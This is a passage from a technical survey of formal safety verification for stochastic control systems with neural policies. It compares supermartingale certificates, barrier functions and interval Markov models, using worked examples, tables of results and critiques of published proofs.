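where the first sum runs over i and the second over all pairs i, j. GV is the average rate at which V changes, so the expected decrease condition becomes GV(x) ≤ −ζ for a fixed ζ > 0.

The second-derivative term can reverse a conclusion drawn from the drift alone. Take dX = 0.4·X dt + X dW with a positive starting value. Without the noise, X grows without limit. For V = x^0.1, the drift contributes 0.04·V to the generator and the noise contributes −0.045·V, so V falls on average. The noise drives X to zero with probability 1, although a few runs become so large that the mean of X grows like e^(0.4t).

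In continuous time, the verifier does not have to average V over the next state or divide the noise into cells, because the noise enters only through g·gᵀ. However, it has to bound the second derivatives of the network V, and those bounds are loose. V also needs smooth activation functions such as softplus or the hyperbolic tangent, because ReLU is not differentiable at zero. The guarantee assumes that the controller updates its action continuously, but a digital controller holds each action until its next update.

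### Reaching a target and staying there

Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, trained the first neural certificates with formal guarantees for such systems. Their rule covers a policy that should reach the target safely and then remain in it. It uses four levels, s₁ < s₂ < r₁ < r₂. If the sets do not change with time, the conditions are:

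- V ≥ 0 at every state, V ≤ r₁ on X₀ and V ≥ r₂ on X_U;
- GV ≤ −ζ at every state outside the target with V ≤ r₂;
- every state with V ≤ s₂ lies in the target;
- GV ≤ −ζ also inside the target, wherever V lies between s₁ and r₂.

The first two conditions imply a reach-avoid probability of at least 1 − r₁/r₂ by the same argument as for a RASM. According to the theorem, the system then also stays in the target forever with probability at least 1 − s₁/s₂.

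The claim about staying in the target doesn't follow. The proof applies Ville's inequality to V after V has dropped to s₁, which requires V to keep falling on average. But the conditions allow V to rise where it is below s₁, so the system can leave that inner region repeatedly. Each time, it has some chance of ending up outside the target, and over unlimited time the probability that this happens at least once can reach 1.

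This happens in one of the two experiments, a pendulum with constant noise on its velocity. The target limits the velocity to between −4 and 4. From any state in the target, the noise pushes the velocity past that limit within one second with at least some fixed positive probability. The probability of staying forever is therefore 0, not the certified 0.9. The paper's assumptions exclude this system because they require the noise to vanish at the point where the controller holds the state. Requiring GV ≤ 0 in the inner region as well repairs the theorem. The bound on staying still applies only to runs that have reached the target, so two bounds of 0.9 give a bound of 0.81 on the probability of reaching the target and staying there.

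### Training on samples, checking on cells

The policy is fixed, and the learner trains only V. In each training step, it samples 256 states and sums the amounts by which V violates the conditions there, using exact formulas for the network's derivatives. The training targets exceed the specification's requirements. For example, when both bounds are 0.9, the ratios r₂/r₁ and s₂/s₁ must be at least 10, and the training target is 40.

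After every 1,000 training steps, a verifier divides the state space into cells, 400 by 400 for the pendulum. It uses interval bound propagation to bound V and GV on each cell, and splits any cell where the bound on GV is not negative into four. If the check still fails after five rounds of splitting, training continues.

The published check tests the decrease only on cells where the bounds on V lie entirely between s₁ and r₂. It skips cells where V may cross one of these levels, although runs pass through them and the theorem requires a decrease on part of them. A correct implementation must include these cells. It must also handle runs that leave the box, since only two corners of the pendulum's box count as unsafe.

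The pendulum starts near its hanging position and has to swing up. The motor's maximum torque is about eight times the largest torque that gravity exerts, so it can lift the pole directly. The policy has hidden layers of 64 units, and reinforcement learning had trained it on the pendulum without noise. The second system is a two-dimensional geometric Brownian motion, in which the noise is proportional to the state, under the policy π(x) = −x. Neustroev and colleagues ran five random seeds on a laptop:

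| System | Verifier runs needed | Time per verifier run |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2 | 14.9 s |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 11.2 | 21.1 s |

Both specifications asked for 0.9 on arrival and 0.9 on staying. The times exclude the training between the checks.

### Putting the conditions into the loss

*Training with Hard Constraints* merges the learner and the verifier of the usual loop into one program. Its certificate has to satisfy the first three conditions of a RASM, and GV < 0 at every state outside the target and the unsafe set. The method divides the state space into cells and computes guaranteed bounds on V and GV for each cell. The loss adds up the worst possible violations. The term for the decrease on a cell, for example, is

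max( upper bound on GV over the cell + a small constant, 0 ).

When the training loss is zero, every condition holds at every state, so the proof is complete. The method does not need sampled states or counterexamples.

The bounds are formulas in the network's weights, so gradient descent can act on them directly. If GV is at most −0.3 on a cell but the interval calculation gives an upper bound of 0.1, a sample-based loss would be zero there, and a verifier would have to split the cell. The new loss adds a little over 0.1 for this cell. The learner can remove this term either by making V fall faster or by finding weights that give tighter interval bounds.

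The method still has to refine its grid, so every few epochs it splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin. The paper proves that if a network satisfies the conditions strictly, its loss reaches zero once the cells are small enough, but it does not prove that gradient descent finds such a network.

Training the controller together with V requires no new loss. The controller appears only in GV, so only the decrease term adjusts it, pushing it towards behaviour that the current certificate can prove. All the certificates in the table below are for a threshold of 0.95. The controller is given in the first five rows and trained in the last four.

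| System | State variables | Time | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 7 minutes | 9,227 |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | 14 seconds | 607 |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | 11 minutes | 7,319 |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | 71 minutes | 61,228 |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | 32 hours | 342,208 |
| Pendulum, joint training | 2 | 5 minutes | 3,944 |
| Geometric Brownian motion with an off-centre target, joint training | 2 | 6 minutes | 1,681 |
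| Lorenz system, joint training | 3 | 4 hours | 68,502 |
| XV-15 aircraft, joint training | 3 | 23 hours | 167,411 |

The researchers also ran the code of Neustroev and colleagues without the conditions on staying. It was faster on the pendulum (129 seconds against 423) and slower on the two-dimensional Brownian motion (54 seconds against 14). In three dimensions it ran out of memory at 434,186 cells. The new loss therefore mainly reduces the number of cells, which determines whether a three-dimensional problem fits into memory.

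Computation time grows quickly with dimension, as the jump to 32 hours shows, but the five-dimensional task is easy in other respects. In every dimension, the controlled drift combines a pull of −1.5·x towards the origin with a rotation, which leaves the distance |x| unchanged. For V = |x|⁷⁴, a hand calculation shows that GV is at most −2.96·V. In the five-dimensional task, |x|² is at most 15,700 on the initial set and at least 25,600 in the unsafe box, so the failure probability is at most (15,700/25,600)³⁷, or about 0.000000014. Unlike the trained certificate, this calculation doesn't count leaving the domain as a failure. In two dimensions, where the starting points lie almost as far out as the unsafe strip, the same function gives a lower bound of only 0.875 on the reach-avoid probability, and the network gives a higher one.

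The jointly trained controllers are small. The pendulum controller has eight hidden units, and the XV-15 controller has 64. The XV-15 is a tilt-rotor aircraft that has to pass from slow flight to forward flight while its rotors tilt. The controller for the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaotic motion, is a linear function of the state. All simulated runs of all four systems succeeded.

The Lorenz and aircraft results need one more check. In both systems as printed, a single noise source drives all three coordinates, so the generator contains mixed derivatives such as ∂²V/∂x₁∂x₂. The paper's general formula includes these terms, but its appendix derives only the unmixed second derivatives. If the software follows the appendix, the two proofs are valid only for systems in which each coordinate has its own independent noise.

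For higher dimensions, the paper uses the sampled variant described earlier, which leaves a small region unchecked. This variant optimises only the last layer of the network. The conditions are linear in that layer's weights, so a linear program can handle a million sampled states. In ten dimensions this took 94 seconds, and the unchecked region contained at most 0.013% of the sampling distribution, at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹. Without the linear program, the pre-trained network violated a condition at one or more of the sampled states in every case.

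### Splitting a task into steps

A long route through several rooms is hard to certify with one function, because V has to fall along the whole route and be high at every wall. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* therefore splits the task into a graph. Each node is a region of states, and each edge is a reach-avoid task from one region to the next with its own unsafe set. The algorithm trains a separate policy with a RASM for each edge. The combined controller follows one policy until the system reaches the next region and then switches to the next policy, so it must store which edge it is on.

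Suppose a path has three steps with proved bounds of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98. The whole path then succeeds with probability at least

0.95 · 0.90 · 0.98 ≈ 0.838.

This product does not assume that the steps are independent, because each bound holds from every state in its step's starting region. The second policy therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.90 wherever in the second region the first policy leaves the system.

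If there is also a direct edge from the start to the third region with a bound of 0.87, the algorithm uses that edge, because 0.87 is greater than 0.95 · 0.90 = 0.855. The whole task then has a bound of about 0.853. The algorithm goes through the regions in order and stores the best product for each. It does not train policies for edges out of a region whose product is below the required threshold, because further steps can only lower the product. For each edge, it also searches for the highest threshold that training can reach.

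Longer paths need a stronger bound on each step. To prove 0.99 for a path of three equal steps, each step needs about 0.9967, and V has to rise to λ = 299 instead of 100. With ten steps, λ is about 995. This is why the same paper introduced the multiplicative RASM, which proves a better bound with the same λ.

In the nine-room experiment, the agent must get from one corner room to the opposite one without touching a wall. The method of Žikelić and colleagues failed on the whole task, and the policy that reinforcement learning produced for it sometimes hit a wall. The new algorithm, limited to four hours per step, certified nine steps between rooms, with bounds from 57.7% to 75.1%. The best complete path combined bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, for a published overall bound of 33.0%.

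Splitting a task into shorter steps doesn't always improve the bound. One certified step that crosses two rooms has a lower bound of 57.7% on its success probability, while the bounds for two shorter steps over the same distance multiply to 53.6%. However, the route that the researchers call the simplest decomposition failed because the algorithm could not certify one of its steps.

The 33% guarantee is probably far below the true probability, since none of the plotted runs touched a wall. Multiplying the step bounds compounds their looseness. Step bounds close to 1 would remove most of this loss, since three steps certified at 0.9999 give a guarantee of 0.9997.

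### Requirements that never end

The graph method handles sequences of steps and choices between them, but each task ends when the system reaches the last region. A patrol robot's task may never end. For example, the robot may have to satisfy the condition "if the battery keeps running low, the robot keeps returning to the charger." Such conditions can be written as Streett pairs. A Streett pair (A, B) consists of two sets of states, and the system satisfies it by visiting A only finitely often or visiting B infinitely often. In the example, A contains the states with a low battery and B contains the states at the charger. Any requirement in linear temporal logic reduces to a finite list of such pairs once the system's state also includes the state of an automaton that tracks progress on the requirement.

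Abate, Giacobbe and Roy introduced Streett supermartingales in 2024. For each pair, a non-negative function V has to meet three conditions:

- V falls on average by at least ε at every state in A that is not in B;
- V rises on average by at most a fixed amount M at every state in B;
- V does not rise on average anywhere else.

If a run visits B only finitely often, then after the last visit V never rises on average, and it falls by ε on average at each visit to A. Since V cannot go below zero, the run can visit A only finitely often, so the requirement holds with probability 1.

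Quantitative versions followed in 2025 for requirements that hold only with some probability. They add a region I and a stochastic barrier function that bounds the probability of ever leaving I. The other certificate then has to work only inside I. If the system stays in I forever with probability at least 0.95, it meets the requirement with at least that probability.

These rules are sufficient but not necessary, as a casino example from Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues (2026) shows. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets 1 dollar on each toss of a fair coin. If his balance falls below zero, the casino lends him money, but the coin is biased against him while he is in debt. With a bias of 0.2, he wins each toss in debt with probability 0.4. A gambler who owes 1 dollar then gets back to zero with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. Each spell in debt therefore has a 1/3 chance of never ending, so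 with probability 1 he ends up in debt forever.

In the Streett pair (A, B), A is the set of balances of zero or more and B is empty. No Streett supermartingale exists for this pair, because it would have to fall by ε in expectation at every visit to A, so the mean number of visits would be finite. But with a fair coin and no upper limit on winnings, the mean time until the gambler first falls into debt is infinite.

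Their solution adds a region J for each pair. From J, the system returns to A with a probability below some fixed number less than 1. In the casino, J is the set of all debts. The second condition is that from every state in I, the system reaches B or J, or leaves I, with probability 1. If the system returns to J infinitely often, it has infinitely many chances to avoid A for good, so it can visit A only finitely often. A certificate for the second condition does not have to fall by a fixed amount at each step. In the casino, the balance plus 1, set to zero for debts, is enough, because it never rises on average and falls by 1 with probability ½ at each toss.

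Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues prove that suitable regions exist for every Markov chain whose transition probabilities don't change over time, including chains with a continuum of states. The resulting bound can be made as close to the true probability as desired, and it is exact if the requirement holds with probability 1. Turning the regions into supermartingale certificates also requires a complete rule for proving that a system reaches a set with probability 1. The two rules they use are complete only for systems with countably many states. The result therefore doesn't show that every noisy pendulum that meets its requirement has such a certificate, or that a neural network of reasonable size could represent one.

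The continuous-time methods and the graph method have certified neural policies. The 2024 algorithm for Streett supermartingales instead searches for polynomial or piecewise linear certificates and controllers. Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues illustrate their rules with the casino example, which has no controller. The maze experiment with temporal logic tasks is the closest one with learned behaviour, but its state space was finite.

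## Certificates and finite models as approximations of one calculation

The maze tasks had finitely many states, so PRISM could calculate their probabilities directly. Systems with a continuum of states first require building a finite model. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) show in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* that finite models and barrier functions approximate the same calculation, a recursion that runs backwards from the last step.

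### Building a finite model of a neural policy

Suppose the state is a single number and one step reads

x′ = x + π(x) + ω,

with ω spread uniformly between −1 and 1. A run succeeds when x falls below 0 and fails when x rises above 2. The policy is a network with one hidden ReLU unit, π(x) = −0.4 − 0.2·ReLU(x). The construction has four steps:

1. Cut the undecided states into regions. Two are enough for an illustration: A from 0 to 1 and B from 1 to 2. The target and the unsafe set are one region each.
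2. Bound the policy's action on each region. Interval bound propagation gives [−0.6, −0.4] on A and [−0.8, −0.6] on B.
3. Bound the probability of moving from each region to every other. The next state is uniform over an interval of width 2 centred on x + π(x), so these bounds follow from the range of x + π(x). Linear bounds keep track of the fact that the action depends on x. Here x + π(x) = 0.8x − 0.4, which runs from −0.4 to 0.4 on A and from 0.4 to 1.2 on B.
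4. Calculate the probability of success, assuming the worst probabilities that the bounds allow.

Step 3 gives the following intervals:

| From | To the target | To A | To B | To the unsafe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 |

For step 4, let a and b be the worst-case probabilities of success from A and B. The solver first gives every destination its lowest probability, and then hands out the remainder, starting with the destination from which success is least likely. From B, for example, the lowest probabilities add up to 0.6. Of the remaining 0.4, the unsafe set takes 0.1 and B takes 0.3. This gives

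a = 0.3 + 0.5·a + 0.2·b,
b = 0.4·a + 0.5·b,

so a ≈ 0.88 and b ≈ 0.71. These are proved lower bounds on the reach-avoid probability from every state in A and in B. With the plain interval bounds from step 2, the same calculation would give only 0.63 and 0.38.

The true probability is above 0.99 everywhere in A, and it is between 0.88 and 0.90 at x = 2, the worst point of B. The model is too pessimistic because it does not track the system's position within a region. In the model, a run can go from A to B and then straight into the unsafe set. In the real system, x′ is at most 0.8x + 0.6, so a run that starts at 1 can reach at most 1.4, 1.72 and 1.98 after one, two and three steps. Smaller regions remove most of this error.

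Because the policy is fixed, the model contains no decisions and is usually called an interval Markov chain. If each region has several available actions, the model becomes an interval Markov decision process, and a solver can choose the best action in each region against the worst-case probabilities. This produces a new policy, stored as a lookup table, and not a proof about the neural network.

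### Policies that choose among a few actions

Neural policies often choose from a short list of actions, such as pushing left or right. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bounds the network's output on each region by interval propagation and splits the region until the network picks a single action on each piece. The policy's action is then known, and the only remaining randomness is in how the system responds.

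Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat policies that pick their actions at random. The network has one output per action, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each output and divides by the sum. For each region, a mixed-integer linear program finds the lowest and highest value of every output. An action's highest possible probability then comes from its own highest output and the lowest outputs of its competitors. If two outputs lie in [1, 2] and [0, 0.5], the first action has a probability of at most e²/(e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88 and at least e¹/(e¹ + e^0.5) ≈ 0.62. (The printed formula uses 1 minus the competitor's lowest output, surely a misprint, which would give an invalid upper bound of 0.73 here.)

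If the interval for some action is too wide, the program samples the policy inside the region, looks for the cut that best separates states with high and low probabilities, and splits the region there. Bacci and Parker need a decision process because their model contains choices. A region consists of several pieces, and the solver assumes that the system is in the worst one. Their environment is deterministic, so each state has only as many successors as there are actions.

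With continuous noise, step 3 needs integrals. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2022) bounds these integrals for Gaussian noise when the dynamics are a neural network. It encloses the network between two linear functions on each region, so the mean of the next state must lie in a polygon. The probability of landing in a given box is highest when that mean is at the centre of the box and falls as the mean moves away in any direction. Its minimum over the polygon is therefore at a corner, and finding its maximum is a convex problem. A policy network inside known dynamics needs the same kind of bound. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (2021) handles such a policy by using a logical variable for whether each ReLU unit is on or off, and computes only upper bounds on the probabilities of moving between cells.

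### The backward recursion

Let Fₙ(x) be the probability that the system enters the unsafe set within n steps from state x. With no steps left, F₀ is 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere. For n ≥ 1, Fₙ is 1 on the unsafe set, and at every safe state

Fₙ(x) = E[Fₙ₋₁(x′)].

The probability of staying safe for H steps is 1 − F_H(x). A computer can't carry out the recursion exactly, for the same reason it can't solve the equation for h.

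A barrier function B replaces the first function in the recursion. F₀ jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the safe set, and B is a smooth function that is never below it, so B is at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 on the unsafe set. Averaging preserves the inequality, so starting the recursion from B instead of F₀ overestimates every later Fₙ. This alone saves no work, since the averages remain. The barrier method avoids them with the allowance β of Mathiesen and colleagues, which bounds the expected increase of B in one step from any safe state. Each stage then adds at most β, so Fₙ(x) ≤ B(x) + β·n. If η is the highest value of B on the initial set, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least

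1 − (η + β·H).

This is their bound, with η for their γ. The starting position contributes η to the bound, and each step adds β, wherever the system is.

A finite model keeps all the stages of the recursion but replaces each Fₙ with a function that is constant on every region. The constant for a region is the highest value the averaging step gives there, so it is never too low. An interval model gives a slightly looser bound, because each transition probability can be chosen separately from its interval, provided that they add up to 1. Neither calculation needs a β.

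### A random walk between two walls

Laurenti and Lahijanian compare the methods on the random walk x′ = x + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. The safe set is [−1, 1], runs start between −0.25 and 0.25, and the horizon is 10 steps.

The function B(x) = x² is a barrier function for this walk. It is at least 1 outside the safe set and at most 0.0625 on the initial set. Each step raises it by 0.01 on average, which is the variance of the noise. The bound is therefore 1 − (0.0625 + 0.1) = 0.8375. The next table compares it with the published results and with a second function made by hand, which is zero for |x| < 0.12 and ((|x| − 0.12)/0.88)² elsewhere.

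| Method | Proved probability of staying safe |
|---|---|
| F₀ itself as the barrier function | 0 |
| x², by hand | 0.8375 |
| Fitted polynomial of degree 4 | 0.8275 |
| Fitted polynomial of degree 16 | 0.8386 |
| Neural network, two layers of 32 units | 0.802 |
| Square with a flat bottom, by hand | 0.849 |
| Interval model with 20 cells | 0.75 |
| Interval model with 100 cells | 0.975 |
| True probability, as published | 0.9884 |

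The first row shows why B should not be F₀. A walker at the edge of the safe set leaves it on the next step with probability ½, so β is ½. Over ten steps this adds up to 5, which makes the bound −4. β has to cover the worst safe state and applies to every step, even though almost no run gets near the edge. A smooth B spreads the increase over the whole safe set, which raises η slightly and lowers β a lot.

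For degree 2, the paper reports a bound of 0.001, although x² proves a bound of 0.8375. The published degree-4 polynomial also gives a worse bound than x². The low-degree results therefore reflect the numerical solver more than the method. But a better search cannot close the gap between the bounds from the best barrier functions and 0.9884.

To see why, suppose each run is stopped by a rule that depends only on the states seen so far. Until the walk leaves the safe set, B(xₜ) − β·t never rises on average, so the probability of leaving before the rule stops the run is at most η plus β times the mean number of steps. The bound η + 10·β therefore holds for every rule that takes 10 steps on average, not only for stopping after exactly 10 steps. Consider runs that start at 0.25 and stop as soon as the state falls below about 0.18. Most end almost at once and a few go on for very long, with a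 mean of about 10 steps. Roughly 13% leave the safe set, so η + 10·β is at least about 0.13 for every barrier function, and none can prove a probability much above 0.87.

This limit does not apply to the time-varying certificates because they approximate the recursion stage by stage, as a finite model does, but with polynomials instead of constants.

### Why finer cells converge

Let δ be the width of the cells and L a Lipschitz constant for the transition probabilities, so that moving the current state by δ changes them by at most L·δ. Rounding up over a cell then adds an error of at most L·δ at each stage, and at most H·L·δ in total. For any ε > 0, Laurenti and Lahijanian obtain an error of at most ε with cells of width

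δ ≤ ε/(H·L).

This works at every state simultaneously. It also works when the policy is chosen using the model, and that policy's safety probability then converges to the best possible one. The barrier method has no counterpart to δ, because a richer family of functions B improves the bound only up to the limit set by the constant β.

The published proof has a small gap, because it defines L using the probability of a single cell but applies it to a sum over all cells. For Gaussian noise, that sum also shrinks in proportion to δ, so the conclusion holds with a suitable constant.

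The formula greatly overstates the number of cells needed. In the random walk, L is about 4, so the formula requires 8,000 cells of width 0.00025 for an error of 0.01. With 100 cells, it allows an error of 0.8, while the actual error was about 0.013. Laurenti and Lahijanian therefore recommend running the recursion a second time with minima in place of maxima. This gives an upper bound on the safety probability, and the error is at most the difference between the two bounds.

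### The recursion for reach-avoid

The time-varying certificates are based on the reach-avoid recursion, which gives the probability of success within a given number of steps. A reach-avoid proof needs a lower bound on this probability, whereas a safety proof needs an upper bound on Fₙ, so one can't simply reuse the barrier function.

Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, derive suitable conditions directly from the recursion. In the simplest version, there is a number β ≥ 0 and a function v with

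- v(x) ≤ 0 at every undecided state;
- v(x) ≤ 1 − β·H on the target, and v(x) ≤ −β·H on the unsafe set;
- E[v(x′)] ≥ v(x) + β at every undecided state.

Then the system reaches the target safely within H steps with probability at least v(x) + β·H. The proof adds the remaining steps one at a time, as for barrier functions, with the inequalities reversed.

For the walk on eleven states, let v(x) = −x/10, β = 0.04 and H = 25. The walker moves down by 0.4 per step on average, so v rises by exactly β on average. As required, v is 0 at the target and −1 at state 10. From state 2 the bound is −0.2 + 1 = 0.8. The RASM x/2 gave the same bound, but without the deadline of 25 steps.

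The full conditions also contain a factor α, with E[v(x′)] ≥ v(x)/α + β. The corresponding factor for barrier functions lets B grow by a percentage as well as by a fixed amount. For the Gaussian walk with 20 steps and a start between −0.1 and 0.1, x² gives an upper bound of 0.01 + 20·0.01 = 0.21 on the probability of leaving, and a fitted polynomial does no better when α is 1. With α = 0.96, which allows growth of about 4% per step, the bound falls to 0.19. The true probability is about 0.04.

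Chen and colleagues test their reach-avoid conditions on the system

x′ = (−0.5 + ω)·x,

with ω uniform between −1 and 1. The run starts at −0.9 and has 50 steps to reach [−0.6, 0.6] without leaving [−1, 1]. The true probability is 0.7708. Polynomials of degree 2 prove 0.2027, degree 8 proves 0.4136, and degree 14 proves 0.6080. Xue's earlier finite-time conditions gave 0.1591 at degree 2 and 0.5732 at degree 14.

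Most of the remaining gap comes from using polynomials. Let h(x) be the true probability of success and T(x) the mean number of steps until the run is decided. The function h(x) − 0.0195·T(x) − 50·0.0195 satisfies the conditions with α = 1 and proves a bound of about 0.745. It jumps at the edges of the target and the safe set, and a polynomial needs a high degree to approximate those jumps well.

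### When there is no deadline

The error bound H·L·δ gives no guarantee when H is infinite. *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) shows that small one-step errors can cause large errors over an infinite horizon. Suppose a system stays in its safe set forever with probability 1. If we change it so that at each step it has a one-in-a-million chance of jumping to a random state that may be unsafe, the transition probabilities hardly change, but the system eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1. An arbitrarily small one-step error can therefore change an infinite-horizon probability from 1 to 0.

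The exact reach-avoid probability solves h(x) = E[h(x′)] at undecided states, but other functions may solve it too. If the system stays at some undecided state forever, any number satisfies the equation there. Tkachev and Abate recall that the true probability is the smallest non-negative solution. A non-negative function whose expected value never increases is at least as large as this solution, so a barrier function needs no further condition to bound the probability of a crash. A proposed lower bound on the probability of arrival, however, might lie below a larger, false solution and still exceed the true probability. Reach-avoid certificates exclude that case with the fixed decrease ε, a discount factor or the assumption that every run is decided.

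The trouble comes from absorbing sets, which the system never leaves after entering them. Tkachev and Abate prove that if the undecided states form a compact set with no absorbing subset, and the dynamics are continuous, there are a number of steps m and a probability ρ < 1 such that, from every undecided state, the system is still undecided after m steps with probability at most ρ. After n steps the probability is then at most ρ raised to the power n/m, rounded down. A success after step n requires the run to be undecided until then, so the probability of success within n steps differs from the unlimited one by no more than this. (The bound in the paper has an unnecessary extra factor of m/(1−ρ).)

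In the example with regions A and B, m is 2 and ρ is 0.6875. After 40 steps, the chance that a run is still undecided is at most 0.6875²⁰, or about 0.0006. One can choose n large enough to make this chance small, then choose cells fine enough for n steps. Refined finite models therefore converge to the true reach-avoid probability even without a deadline, provided that the system cannot get stuck among the undecided states.

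If a run can get stuck in an absorbing set of undecided states, Tkachev and Abate cut out a neighbourhood of that set and count every run that enters it as a failure. The resulting error is at most the highest probability of success from inside the neighbourhood. To bound this probability, they use a non-negative function g that is zero on the absorbing set and does not rise on average near it. If g does not rise on average wherever it is below 10, and all those states are undecided, then by Ville's inequality a run starting where g ≤ 0.1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a state where g ≥ 10. The run must reach such a state before it can reach the target, so its probability of success is also at most 1%. The finite-model method therefore also needs a supermartingale certificate in this case, but only near the absorbing set.

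### Width of the intervals and possible progress

The error bound of an ordinary finite Markov chain, built from one representative point per cell, grows in proportion to the horizon. Interval models don't have to add up errors this way and can give bounds with no deadline, such as 0.88 and 0.71. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) also describes them as the more natural choice for unlimited horizons. Žikelić and colleagues' criticism that most finite models accumulate error therefore doesn't apply to interval models in the same form.

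Meng and Liu (2022) prove in *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Verification of Stochastic Systems* that an interval model is sound for every requirement in linear temporal logic, meaning that the range of probabilities it allows contains the true one. The model's transition probabilities may even differ from step to step. In their three-state example, the system stays in the first state with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, and otherwise moves to one of the other two and never returns. After two steps, the probability that it is still in the first state is between 1/16 and 9/16. It still leaves eventually with probability 1, because its chance of leaving is at least 1/4 at each step.

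Now suppose the probability of leaving lies between 0 and one in a million. This interval is far narrower, but the model still allows both a system that never leaves and one that eventually leaves with probability 1. This example contradicts Meng and Liu's claim that the range of satisfaction probabilities shrinks to zero as the intervals do. For a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, it matters more that the intervals have positive lower ends along some path to the target than that they are narrow.

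Their main theorem instead shows, roughly, that a fine enough model allows only transitions that the original system could also produce under a slightly stronger random disturbance. If such a disturbance would break a property, like staying safe forever in the example of Tkachev and Abate, that property may therefore be impossible to prove with the model, however fine the cells are.

### A solved finite model is a certificate

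In the example with two regions, let v be 1 on the target, 0 on the unsafe set, about 0.88 on A and about 0.71 on B, using the unrounded solutions for the last two. The solver used the worst allowed probabilities, so from every state in A or B, the true average of v after one step is at least its current value. This is the undiscounted condition v(x) ≤ E[v(x′)], and since every run is decided, v is a valid certificate. Unlike a neural certificate, which is continuous, v is constant on each region and jumps between them.

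The methods therefore differ in how they look for v. With finite models, refining the cells is routine and brings the bound as close to the true probability as desired, under the conditions above. The completeness theorems for certificates, such as the one for the discounted condition, even allow absorbing sets among the undecided states, but they prove only that a suitable function exists and don't show how to find it.

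## Measured cost, tightness and reuse of the two approaches

Refining a finite model tightens its bound but adds cells, so the practical question is how tight a bound a given amount of computing gives. Few experiments compare the two approaches directly. Laurenti and Lahijanian ran barrier functions and interval models on the same problem, but it was a one-dimensional random walk without a controller. Bacci and Parker's experiments use only finite models, and those of Žikelić and colleagues and of Badings and colleagues use only certificates. The maze experiment of Abate and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison because it used PRISM to check the certificates' verdicts, but a maze has finitely many states, so neither method had to approximate anything.

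### Bounds and effort on the random walk

On the random walk between two walls, the bound from polynomial barrier functions stopped improving early. It was 0.8379 at degree 8 and 0.8386 at degrees 12 and 16, about 0.15 below the true safety probability of 0.9884. The interval model's error fell from 0.237 with 20 cells to 0.013 with 100 cells, a factor of almost 18, while the convergence theorem guarantees only a factor of five for this increase. If the error continues to shrink at a rate between these two, reaching 0.001 would take roughly 430 to 1,340 cells.

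Laurenti and Lahijanian compare effort by counting optimisation problems, which they warn is not the same as running time. The interval model needs one small linear program per region and time step, so 100 cells, the unsafe region and 10 steps require 1,010. Solving each takes little more than sorting the regions by their current value. The barrier method solves a single larger problem. Both methods need little computation in one dimension. In three dimensions, cells of the same width number a million, so the interval model needs ten million linear programs and bounds on the transition probabilities for a trillion pairs of cells. Barrier functions also need more computation as the dimension grows, because polynomials have more terms and a neural barrier function must be checked over the whole state space.

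Piecewise barrier functions, which have a separate formula or just a separate constant on each cell, lie between the two methods. The barrier theorem allows them because B only has to be continuous almost everywhere, and Laurenti and Lahijanian note that they often help with nonlinear dynamics. A barrier function with one constant per cell stores as many numbers as one stage of a finite model. The limit of about 0.87 on this walk still applies to piecewise barrier functions, however small the cells are. The finite model avoids this limit by storing a new set of constants for each of the ten steps.

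### Sharper interval models

An interval model bounds each transition probability separately, so it allows combinations that the real system can't produce. Suppose the system moves to region 5 with probability 0.2 and never to region 6 when it starts at the left end of a cell, and does the reverse when it starts at the right end. In between, the two probabilities add up to 0.2. Each region then gets the interval from 0 to 0.2, and a solver looking for the worst case may set both probabilities to 0, even though the real system moves to one of the two regions with probability 0.2 from anywhere in the cell. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) rules out such combinations by adding intervals for unions of regions. In this example, the interval for the union of regions 5 and 6 forces the two probabilities to sum to 0.2.

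The usual construction also introduces slack by ignoring the independence of noise across coordinates, as *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) points out. If two coordinates have independent noise and each lands in its lower half with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, each of the four combinations has a probability between 0.16 and 0.36. The interval model allows 0.34 for "both lower", 0.34 for "both upper" and 0.16 for each mixed case, so the coordinates can land in the same half with probability 0.68. With independent coordinates, this probability is at most 0.6·0.6 + 0.4·0.4 = 0.52.

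Using the structure can also save memory. With 100 cells per axis in three dimensions, each starting cell needs only 300 intervals when the coordinates are stored separately, instead of a million joint intervals. There are still a million starting cells.

### Finite models of neural policies

Bacci and Parker have measured what finite models achieve on neural policies in two studies. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a deterministic policy network with three hidden layers of 64 units. The only randomness is a hardware fault that, with probability 0.2, makes the system carry out the chosen action twice in one step. The tasks are a pendulum, with two state variables, and a cartpole (a cart that balances a pole), with four.

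The program starts from the initial set and adds only the regions that the system can reach within the seven-step horizon. The pendulum model grew from about 160,000 states to about 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and the run took roughly 50 minutes. The cartpole model had at most about 75,000 states and took roughly 30 minutes. It is smaller despite having twice as many variables because its size depends on where the system can go in seven steps, not on the volume of the state space.

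The output is an upper bound on the failure probability for each part of the initial set. On the pendulum, refinement lowered many of these bounds and proved that failure is impossible within seven steps for some additional parts of the initial set.

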